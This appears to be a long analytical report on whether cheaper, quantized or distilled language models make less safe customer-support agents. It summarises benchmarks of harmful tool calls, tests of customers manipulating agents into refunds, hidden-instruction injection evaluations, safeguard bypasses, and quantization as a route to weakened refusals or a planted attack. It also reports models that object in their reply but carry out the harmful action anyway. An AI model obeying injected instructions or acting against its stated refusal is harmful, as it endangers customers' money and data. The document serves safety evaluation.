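Hardly anyone in this market uses open-weight models, yet these models handle two fifths of all the text. The most useful measure for customers would be the share of conversations, but none of these sources reports it.

OpenRouter is an extreme case. Tunguz, in *Model release exhaustion*, calculated that 84 percent of its tokens in August went to models below the state of the art. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached first place on OpenRouter's leaderboard in September after its usage rose 172 percent in a week. But developers use OpenRouter largely to compare many models and prices, so their choices are a poor guide to what an airline will do.

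Researchers disagree about how much open models have lowered average prices. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, told Phillips that prices fell partly because businesses sent work to open models instead of frontier ones. Ramp found that open-source and Chinese models were not driving the trends in its own data, but this is expected because its index excludes them.

### What support teams buy

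In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support accounted for 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June. Kharazian thinks support teams may be using the models for customer service chatbots, though the data don't show this. Support teams can also use AI to draft replies for staff or summarise calls. If engineers build the company's chatbot, spending on it may be counted under engineering.

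If the support figure is roughly right, support teams must have started new projects or greatly expanded old ones, because moving existing chatbots to cheaper models would have reduced spending. But Ramp introduced the breakdown only in November, so a few large customers or a change in how Ramp assigns spending could have produced much of the jump.

Kharazian expects customer service to rely on cheap, fast models instead of frontier ones. Ryanair's assistant, for example, already runs on Amazon's small Nova 2 Lite. A business that starts with a small model has little room to move to a cheaper one later, so its initial choice affects its customers more than any later switch.

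The clearest reports of businesses moving to cheaper models are about the models their employees use. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies have set defaults that steer staff away from frontier models and towards mid-tier ones such as Terra and Sonnet. It would be risky to assume that businesses treat customer support the same way, because an engineer who gets bad code from a cheaper model can often see the problem and switch back, while a customer who gets bad advice from a cheaper support agent can't switch models.

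No company seems to have said publicly that it moved its support agent to a cheaper model because of the 2026 price cuts. Airbnb comes closest. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which he called good, fast and cheap. Price clearly mattered, but so did speed and quality, and Airbnb chose Qwen before the 2026 cuts.

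Token data also miss many support agents because businesses buy them as finished products. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* reports that the largest AI contracts Ramp saw in 2025 were often for products such as customer service agents that were not tied to one model company. If an agent's seller switched to a cheaper model, as Intercom could with Fin, the buyer's spending in Ramp's data wouldn't change.

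### Agents that exist only because models are cheap

A price cut can also lead a business to build its first support agent. Suppose a retailer gains one cent whenever software answers a question about a late parcel, and each answer uses as many tokens as the refund conversation. The retailer would lose money at Luna's June price of 2.5 cents per answer but make a profit at the August price of half a cent, so it would build the agent after the cut.

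OpenAI says its July price cut makes jobs such as sorting customer interactions affordable at scale. It quotes Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, who says Luna is opening up uses that Replit hadn't expected to build for a long time. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but the surge in tokens is consistent with it. Tunguz estimates that each 1 percent fall in price brings 4.3 percent more tokens on Ramp. This probably far overstates the effect of price alone, because it attributes all the growth to falling prices, even though models also improved and agents spread during the same period.

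A new agent's safety should be compared with whatever customers had before, which might be a telephone queue, a help page or nothing. If the retailer's agent answers a million questions a year and misleads the customer on one in 1,000, it misleads customers 1,000 times. Some of them would have found the right answer on the help page, but many others now get help at night, which they couldn't before. Lower prices can therefore increase both the number of people harmed and the number helped, even if no business switches to a cheaper model.

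## Are cheaper models less safe?

An airline that moves its support agent to a cheaper model may get a less safe one, but price is a poor guide to how much less safe it will be. In an October 2026 test of 30 models, the six most expensive almost never carried out harmful requests. Among the other 24, price predicted safety barely better than chance, and a model's generation predicted it much better. Cheap models appear less safe when users try to manipulate them, but the tests of manipulation cover fewer models and make it hard to separate the effect of price from that of vendor.

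### A test of 30 models

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave each model 21 ordinary office tools, such as one for changing records and one for sending messages, and asked it to do something plainly wrong with them. In one of the 108 scenarios, a user wants an ex-wife's full bank statement to spy on her. Each scenario ran in five languages, with two system prompts and in six versions. One version was a plain request, and the others added a sentence of pressure, such as a claim that the legal department had approved the request. That makes 6,480 trials per model and 194,400 in all.

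The harmful-action rate is the share of trials in which the model makes a tool call that carries out the wrongful request. Calls that only query a database or have empty or trivial settings don't count. A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classifies the remaining calls by whether they serve the harmful purpose. A trial counts as harmful if the model politely refuses but deletes the evidence anyway, and not if it uses a tool to report the request to the compliance department.

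In 8.57 percent of the trials with a substantial tool call, the judge found that the model objected in its reply but made the harmful call anyway. An airline that checked only its agent's replies would miss these cases. The judge does make mistakes. On 83 Portuguese examples, it agreed with one of the researchers 89 percent of the time about whether an action was harmful.

The test only partly resembles a support agent's work. Most of its requests sound as if they come from employees, and their purpose is plain. For an airline, the closest case is a passenger who openly asks for someone else's travel records.

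### Harmful actions and price

Bonás and colleagues used a blended price, which was a quarter of the price per million input tokens plus three quarters of the price per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 for input and $5 for output, so its blended price was $4.00. They sorted the models into four tiers.

| Tier | Blended price | Models | Median harmful-action rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
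| Budget | Up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.53% | 0.39–27.55% |
| Low | $0.32–0.98 | 7 | 6.03% | 0.08–42.28% |
| Mid | $1.14–2.28 | 8 | 4.34% | 0.05–45.99% |
| Premium | Over $2.28 | 6 | 0.17% | 0.00–1.50% |

The premium tier was clearly the safest, but the rates didn't fall steadily as prices rose. The budget tier had a lower median than the low and mid tiers, largely because those two tiers included four models from Alibaba's older Qwen3 family. Without them, the median falls to 0.28 percent in the low tier and about 1.6 percent in the mid tier.

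Across all 30 models, the rank correlation between price and harmful-action rate is −0.378. It would be −1 if every model had a lower rate than all the cheaper ones, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. The more expensive model had the lower rate in 63 percent of all possible pairs, but in only 53 percent of pairs among the 24 models below the premium tier.

The blended price also gives output tokens much more weight than they have in customer service. In the airline's refund conversation, 40,000 of the 42,000 tokens are input. GPT-5 mini had a blended price four times that of DeepSeek V3.2, but without caching discounts, the conversation would have cost the airline nearly the same on either model, 1.4 cents on GPT-5 mini and 1.2 cents on DeepSeek.

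### Why a high price doesn't make a model safe

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the blended price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $4.75 to $0.95. This moved Luna from Lumen-bench's premium tier to its low tier in a day, but the model was just as safe as before. A high price therefore doesn't itself prevent harm. More likely, price correlates with safety because expensive models tend to be larger or newer, or to come from vendors that put more work into safety tuning.

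The premium tier also mixes flagships with smaller and older models. It includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also Claude Haiku 4.5, which was Anthropic's small, cheap model at the time, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already replaced. The other two are Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and Sabiá-4, made by the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, where the researchers work. Because the tier has only six models and they differ so much, its low median is weak evidence of what an airline gets for paying more. Prices have also changed. Haiku 4.5's successor had a blended price of $0.40 in November 2026, which would put it in the low tier.

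A low harmful-action rate can also mean a model is bad at using its tools. Bonás and colleagues checked for this by giving each model 110 trials of legitimate tasks, such as paying an approved invoice. Haiku 4.5 never took a harmful action in the main test, but it completed only 61 of the legitimate trials. DeepSeek V3.2 had a harmful-action rate of 0.28 percent and completed 51.

Still, weak tool use doesn't explain the results as a whole. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 legitimate trials and took no harmful actions. Bonás and colleagues also paired the legitimate tasks with harmful requests that needed the same kind of tool. The harmful-action rate was 9.9 percent in pairs where the model completed the legitimate task, about the same as the 9.5 percent for all pairs.

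### Smaller models and newer models

Comparing models from the same vendor removes some of the other differences between cheaper and more expensive models. The table gives each model's blended price and harmful-action rate.

| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | $6.50, 1.50% | $1.30, 6.36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | $9.50, 0.00% | $1.19, 2.31% |
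| Sabiá-4 and Sabiazinho-4 | $3.25, 1.22% | $0.65, 6.03% |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | $0.15, 0.56% | $0.11, 0.88% |
| Mistral Large and Mistral Small | $1.25, 8.41% | $0.49, 7.99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | $0.27, 27.55% | $0.04, 23.75% |

An airline that switched from GPT-4.1 to its mini version would have paid a fifth as much for a model that carried out about four times as many harmful requests. The smaller Mistral and Llama models did slightly better than the larger ones, but size may not be the reason. Mistral Small is the newer of the two Mistral models. Llama 3.1 8B was poor at using tools and completed only 22 of the 110 legitimate trials, compared with 97 for the larger Llama.

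The differences between generations are much bigger. Qwen3-8B carried out 42.28 percent of the harmful requests. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer Alibaba model of about the same size, carried out 2.53 percent and cost less than a quarter as much. It still completed 99 of the 110 trials of legitimate work, compared with 105 for the older model.

OpenAI's small models also improved, from 6.36 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.05 percent for GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini completed only 74 legitimate trials, while GPT-4.1 mini completed 98. Part of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-5 mini refusing or failing more often in general, which an airline's passengers would notice as worse service.

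### Instructions and language

Bonás and colleagues tested each model with a neutral system prompt and with one that also told it to consider every request carefully and refuse anything unethical, illegal or harmful. The harmful-action rate was 13.64 percent with the neutral prompt and 2.76 percent with the added instruction. The instruction is about 30 words long, so at Claude Haiku 5.5's list price, an airline could add it to 120,000 conversations a day for less than a dollar.

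The published averages imply that the instruction lowered the harmful-action rate by more than 90 percent in the premium tier but by only about 70 percent in the budget tier. In English, budget models that received it still carried out a smaller share of harmful requests than the mid tier, 0.81 percent compared with 2.14 percent.

The budget models' rate rose to 8.43 percent in Hindi and 7.41 percent in Mandarin. The premium models stayed below 0.1 percent in every language. Llama 3.1 8B accounts for about half of the budget tier's Hindi rate, having gone from 1.23 percent in English to 40.22 percent in Hindi. The other eight budget models still average about 4.5 percent in Hindi, roughly six times their rate in English.

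With so few models, the gap in the budget tier isn't statistically significant after Bonás and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons. Some of the gap may also come from the translations, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the scenarios from Portuguese and no bilingual reviewers checked them systematically. But someone trying to misuse an airline's agent can choose the language, so an airline that tests a cheap model only in English could miss the model's worst weakness.

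### Talking a support agent into a refund

Customers who want money they aren't owed often try to trick the agent. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested how well this works in ten kinds of customer service, using 100 scripted messages with methods that included role play and disguised instructions. Two judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5 by how far the agent gave in, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

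The success rates below are adjusted for differences between the services and between the judges. The blended prices use the vendors' list prices in late 2025.

| Model | Adjusted success rate | 95% interval | Blended price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% | $0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% | $7.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% | $7.81 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% | $8.13 |
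| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% | $60.00 |

The cheapest model was the easiest to manipulate and the most expensive was the hardest, but attack success rates didn't track the size of the price differences. GPT-5 cost 20 times as much as DeepSeek v3.2 but was nearly as easy to manipulate. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost the same as GPT-5 and was considerably harder to manipulate. GPT-4o cost only 4 percent more than GPT-5, yet attackers succeeded against it less than half as often. GPT-4o is also the older of the two OpenAI models, so newer models aren't always harder to manipulate.

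The kind of service mattered more than the model. Attackers succeeded about 56 percent of the time in airline support and 28 percent at a hotel front desk, but only 2 to 6 percent of the time in areas such as healthcare portals and second-hand marketplaces. Each figure is based on few examples, because the 100 messages were spread over ten services. Still, a model's average score may understate the risk for an airline.

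Zhang scored only the agent's first reply, and the agents had no tools, so a success usually means that the agent promised something it shouldn't have. After *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a false promise alone can cost an airline money. The test also leaves out repeated attempts, which real attackers can make. Two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also the judges, although they ranked the attack methods in the same order. Vendors have since replaced all five models.

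These results differ greatly from those of Lumen-bench. DeepSeek V3.2 was among the safest models when users asked openly for something harmful, but the worst of the five when they used tricks. Claude Haiku 4.5 similarly took no harmful actions in Lumen-bench but did very badly in Anthropic's own prompt injection test. An airline that wants to protect both refunds and passenger records needs a model that does well on both kinds of test.

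### Government tests of low-priced models

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones. It ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and tried to divert them from their tasks with malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

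When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models, it found an American model that performed about as well as the best of them on 13 benchmarks and cost 35 percent less on average.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on cost when CAISI (2026) tested it in April. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that performed about as well and didn't cost much more per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above. None of these benchmarks involves customer service. At the token prices CAISI used, the airline's refund conversation would cost 2.5 cents on V4 Pro and 1.9 cents on GPT-5.4 mini.

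That evaluation measured ability and cost but didn't test safeguards. CAISI's reports on models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, are not much more useful to an airline. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported on ability, censorship and downloads. The newest report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. This is worrying, but it is weak evidence of how the model would treat a passenger.

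CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a more relevant test, of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that the agent had to work with. None of the publicly known attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

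The DeepSeek R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 evaluations both covered low-priced Chinese models, less than a year apart, but their results differed greatly. This suggests that neither a low price nor a Chinese vendor makes a model easy to hijack. A Chinese AI safety group also found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in its earlier ones, though the model could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

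Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows that progress on safety isn't guaranteed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. They also tested requests for help with cyberattacks, which passengers will rarely make to an airline's chatbot.

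### How much weight the government tests can bear

CAISI's tests are hard to apply to the question of price because they compare American models with Chinese ones. Its security tests compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus, all expensive. The results can't show whether a cheap American model, such as GPT-5.4 mini, would have resisted the attacks any better than a cheap Chinese one.

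CAISI also ran the American models with their vendors' filters on and the Chinese models without any added filters. This is a fair comparison for a business choosing between a vendor's service and a model on its own servers, because each option would come with the same protection it had in the test. But some of the difference may come from the filters rather than the models, and an airline can add its own filters.

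Politics is another reason for caution about CAISI's findings. When CAISI published its 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said they showed that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

Test results can also come out too late to help buyers. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. The official called government testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic.

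The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in its November report that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, a good result from CAISI should reassure an airline somewhat less, although any vendor's model could have hidden weaknesses.

### Price, size, vendor and generation compared

Lumen-bench provides the best comparison of the four because it gave every model the same tasks. Harmful-action rates differ clearly between vendors, but they can differ just as much between models from the same vendor.

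| Vendor | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 0.00% | 2.31% |
| OpenAI | 7 | 0.00% | 6.36% |
| Mistral | 3 | 7.99% | 13.40% |
| Meta | 3 | 3.56% | 27.55% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.25% | 2.53% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 4 | 15.34% | 45.99% |

An airline that knew only that a model came from Google could expect a fairly low rate. If the model came from Alibaba, the airline could predict almost nothing about its rate without also knowing the generation. Knowing the vendor's country wouldn't help either. Two Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, had rates below 0.3 percent, while Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta, had one of the highest.

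Model size is a useful guide to safety mainly within a family, where the larger model usually carries out harmful requests at a lower rate. Across vendors, a larger model can be much less safe. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, carried out about 70 times as many harmful requests as Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion.

Generation is the strongest of the four. Lumen-bench allows six comparisons between an older model and a newer one of similar rank from the same vendor: three from Alibaba, two from OpenAI and one from Meta. The harmful-action rate fell by at least 87 percent in all six. In four of them, the newer model also cost more, so the effects of price and generation are hard to separate. In the other two, the newer model was cheaper, and the rate still fell by 94 percent (Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B) and 87 percent (Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Scout).

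The evidence above concerns open requests for something harmful. The evidence on attempts to manipulate a model is thinner and more mixed. Anthropic's prompt injection results improved greatly from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 while the price fell by 90 percent, but GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in Zhang's test. The vendor may matter more here, since Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Zhang's test and closed American models did best in CAISI's test.

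The effect of switching to a cheaper model therefore depends on what the airline was using before. A business that moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mini cut its blended price by about three quarters and got a lower harmful-action rate, because it also moved up a generation. An airline that moved from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6 Luna in the autumn of 2026 would have stayed within the same generation. The fourfold increase in harmful-action rate from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1 mini is the more relevant warning for that airline, although nobody has run Lumen-bench on the newer pair.

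## What quantization and distillation do to a model's safety

Researchers can isolate the effect of compression by sending a model the same harmful requests before and after compressing it. Comparing the models an airline can choose between wouldn't isolate this effect, because they also differ in age, vendor, training and price. In most of these experiments, storing each of a model's weights in eight bits changes little, but some four-bit versions refuse far fewer harmful requests while answering ordinary questions as well as before. Distillation can also weaken refusals, even if every training example is harmless. The experiments use small open models, so they apply most directly to an airline that runs an open-weight model itself or rents one from a host.

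### Rounding parameters to four bits

Four-bit quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 levels. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rule as

*Q*(*x*) = *s* × round((*x* − *z*)/*s*) + *z*,

where *x* is the original parameter, *s* is the distance between levels and *z* shifts all the levels up or down.

Suppose the parameters in one group range from −0.80 to 0.70. With *s* = 0.1 and *z* = 0, the levels are −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. The computer divides each parameter by 0.1, stores the nearest whole number, and multiplies that number by 0.1 when it needs the parameter.

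| Original | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Value in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | +0.04 |
| −0.26 | −2.6 | −3 | −0.3 | −0.04 |

No error can be larger than half a step, which is 0.05 here. But the most extreme parameter in the group determines the size of the step. If one parameter were 7.0, the levels would have to be about ten times as far apart, and all four parameters in the table would become zero.

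Quantization methods differ mainly in how they limit the damage from reduced precision. GPTQ rounds parameters one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error. AWQ rescales the parameters that matter most for typical text so they lose less precision. GGUF is a file format often used to run models on ordinary computers, and its versions range from about eight bits per parameter down to two.

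### Why a refusal can change when other answers don't

A model generates its reply one token at a time. It scores every possible next token and usually picks one of the highest-scoring. A very simplified model multiplies each of the four parameters in the table by a corresponding number calculated from the passenger's message, then adds the results. The sum is the difference between the highest and second-highest token scores.

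Suppose an impostor's request produces the numbers 2, 2, 2 and 3. With the original parameters, "Sorry" scores 0.06 higher than "Sure" as the first word of the reply. With the rounded parameters, "Sure" scores 0.10 higher, so the reply starts with "Sure". An ordinary question about a departure date might produce 3, 2, 0 and −1. Rounding then shrinks the lead of "Thursday" over "Friday" from 1.52 to 1.40, and the passenger still gets the same answer.

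A real model adds up thousands of such products in each of dozens of layers, but rounding still matters most where two tokens are nearly tied. In an ordinary answer, a near tie is often between two acceptable phrasings, so it hardly matters which one the model picks. At the start of a reply to a harmful request, rounding can determine whether the model refuses or cooperates fully, because the model tends to continue the way it began.

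Standard quantization methods also don't specifically protect refusals. They minimise the average difference between the outputs of the original and the rounded model, as Wee and colleagues point out. Safety tuning changes a model's output in relatively few places, so a method can lose those changes and still have a small average error. The sample text that guides the rounding may not help either. Wee and colleagues used 128 passages from Wikipedia, which contains few refusals.

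### Good quality scores can hide lost refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a business could skip safety tests if a quantized model still did its ordinary work well. The study covers six open-weight models in their baseline formats and 45 quantized versions of them. Each of these 51 versions received 735 prompts that tested quality, such as summaries and coding tasks, and 468 that tested safety.

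In nine versions, quality improved or fell by no more than two percentage points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. A tenth version narrowly missed the two-point limit on quality. The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
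| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

This table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions but only three of the 34 quantized GGUF versions. With GGUF at four bits or more, refusals changed by less than three points in every model, according to the AI judge that scored the answers, although one of the six four-bit versions failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. The four-bit GGUF format stores some parameters more precisely than others, which may explain why it did better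 than AWQ and GPTQ.

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, lost the most refusals. Kadadekar reports changes rather than absolute rates, but a 68-point fall means the original refused at least 68 percent of the harmful requests and the GPTQ version at most 32 percent. Among the remaining refusals, the share that opened with the model's most common phrase fell by about 34 points, and the average length grew by 68 tokens. This fits the idea that rounding disturbs the first words of a reply. An airline that compared the three quantized versions of this model by quality score alone would choose the GPTQ version, which lost the most refusals.

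A model's quality score is not a reliable guide to its safety. Kadadekar paired several measures of quality with several measures of safety, 36 pairs in all. In every pair, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others.

Testing refusals directly is cheap by comparison. Generating and judging the safety answers for all 51 combinations took roughly 50 hours on a single chip, or about one hour each. Kadadekar paid $0.77 an hour to rent a chip for the larger models, and at that rate each version costs less than a dollar to test. A possible shortcut is to check whether a model has started to open its refusals in unusual ways. A score based on such changes flagged all ten versions in the table and cleared 23 of the 45. But Kadadekar fitted the score to the same 45 versions, so it may do worse on others.

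Measurements inside the models only partly support the idea that quantization damages the parameters behind refusals. The neurons that reacted most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this ratio was no higher in the versions whose loss of refusals went unnoticed. The internal direction that separates refusals from other replies barely moved in any version. Something seems to go wrong between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, but these measurements don't show what.

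The study's limits matter for customer service. Its models have at most about 7 billion parameters, and Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 or 70 billion parameters or to frontier models. The safety tests consist of single English messages and don't cover leaks of personal data, so they don't show whether a model would give a passenger's address to an impostor who keeps asking. AI models also judged all the answers. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9 percent of 11,470 answers, and using its judgments didn't change the category of any of the ten versions.

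### Other studies disagree about how much safety is lost

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that even eight-bit quantization made models less safe. Before quantization, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests and Gemma 7B with 9.2 percent. Three of the four quantization methods tested also train the model while compressing it. After four-bit quantization with these methods, Llama complied with 17 to 42 percent of harmful requests and Gemma with 21 to 39 percent. At eight bits, the rates were only slightly lower. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, was 6.65 before quantization and between 6.40 and 6.71 after four-bit quantization.

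The training may explain much of the damage. It used only ten harmless conversations, but even harmless training can weaken refusals. When Chen and colleagues used ten harmful examples instead, the four-bit Llama complied with more than 70 percent of harmful requests with all three methods. An airline that uses its own chat logs for this training should therefore check them for abuse first.

Their fourth method, AWQ, involves no such training. Chen and colleagues tested it while varying the settings that control how the model picks among likely tokens, which makes refusals less reliable even without quantization. Under one of these settings, the original Llama complied with 25.1 percent of harmful requests, the eight-bit version with 39.1 percent and the four-bit version with 42.4 percent. Training can't explain the increase in compliance at eight bits, which is much larger than the one Kadadekar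 measured with eight-bit GGUF.

Eight-bit quantization generally preserved safety better than four-bit in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), which tested five methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two eight-bit methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), kept safety close to that of the original models. A third, SmoothQuant, did the same for two models but made Gemma 7B produce nonsense, which an ordinary quality test would catch. The four-bit methods usually did little harm in English and more in Korean and Arabic. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a safe answer.

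| Model and language | Original | FP8, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3% | 82.3% | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2% | 14.6% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 30.4% | 24.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3% | 81.0% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 79.2% | 77.6% | 72.3% |

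Part of the loss in safety may reflect confusion rather than compliance with harmful requests, because irrelevant and nonsensical answers don't count as safe. Even so, an airline that tested the GPTQ version of Qwen only in English would find no problem and would miss a nine-point drop in the share of safe answers in Arabic.

Al Hakim and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which also had mixed results. One found that heavy quantization made models more vulnerable, while moderate quantization sometimes made them harder to jailbreak. In another, quantized models were better at resisting attacks developed on other models but more vulnerable to attacks aimed at them directly. According to the same summary, Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found that quantization can weaken safety and that larger models behave more consistently across methods than smaller ones.

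Kadadekar's results also suggest that larger models lose less safety when quantized. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 lost 62 to 68 points at 1 billion parameters but 21 to 23 points at 3 billion, and the Mistral 7B versions lost 12 to 16 points. But size isn't the only factor. Phi-2 has almost as many parameters as the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, yet its GPTQ version lost 55 points.

Quantization can also serve as an attack, because someone can publish a model that behaves well until a user quantizes it.

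### Repairing a compressed model

Researchers have developed several repairs, most of which take only an hour or two of computing for a small model. Unlike the others, *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) restores refusals that a model lost in earlier training. It does this during quantization, when the model is being compressed anyway.

| Repair | Model | Measure | Before repair | After repair | Cost |
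|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | Llama 2 7B, 4-bit | Harmful requests answered | 42.2% | 1.8% | 1.2 hours on one chip |
| Alignment-aware quantization | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | SafetyBench score | 57.5 | 60.1 | About 4 extra minutes for a 7B model |
| Q-realign | Llama 2 7B, 8-bit | Harmful requests answered | 40.4% | 7.9% | About 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card |
| Critical weight protection | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | Safe answers in Arabic | 24.7% | 89.1% | A much larger model |

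Q-resafe gives the original and the quantized model the same prompts and trains the quantized one to prefer the original's answers. It changes only the parameters that seem most important for safety. In the result above, Chen and colleagues updated 60 percent of them. Updating 20 percent took half an hour, but the model still answered 13.9 percent of harmful requests. At $2 an hour, the 60 percent update would cost $2.40.

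Wee and colleagues' alignment-aware quantization method adjusts the parameters before rounding so that the model's output stays close to that of the safety-tuned original and away from that of the version before safety tuning. This requires both versions, which are available for many open-weight models. The unquantized Llama 3.1 scored 62.6 on SafetyBench, and their method recovered about half of what the best standard method had lost. On Qwen2 7B, it recovered only 0.3 of the 2.9 points lost. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model that can pick the safe answer from a list may still do what an impostor asks.

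Q-realign could help an airline that retrains an open-weight model on its own support conversations. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, 5 percent of the training examples were harmful, and the retrained model answered 40.4 percent of harmful requests. Q-realign uses the model's internal activity from before retraining to find a boundary between harmful and harmless requests. It then chooses quantization settings that move harmful requests clearly back to the harmful side of the boundary and leave harmless ones where they are. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.0 to 47.2 percent.

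Al Hakim and colleagues leave the parameters that matter most for safety and fairness unrounded. Their repaired Llama was much safer in Arabic than the original, which gave safe answers to only 31.9 percent of harmful requests. But they kept 60 percent of the parameters at 16 bits and the rest at four, so the model needs 70 percent of its original memory, compared with 25 percent if every parameter were stored at four bits. Protecting 20 percent of the parameters would reduce this to 40 percent. On an English test, that version still answered fewer harmful requests than the original.

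Each group tested its own repair, on models with at most 13 billion parameters. The results still suggest that hosts have little reason to sell a damaged model just to save the cost of repairing it. A host is more likely to sell one unknowingly, since a host that checks only quality may never notice that its model needs a repair.

### What a student copies from its teacher

In distillation, the developer can train the student only on the teacher's finished answers, or also on the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens. These probabilities contain more information. If the teacher gives "refund" 60 percent and "voucher" 35 percent, the student learns that both words are plausible.

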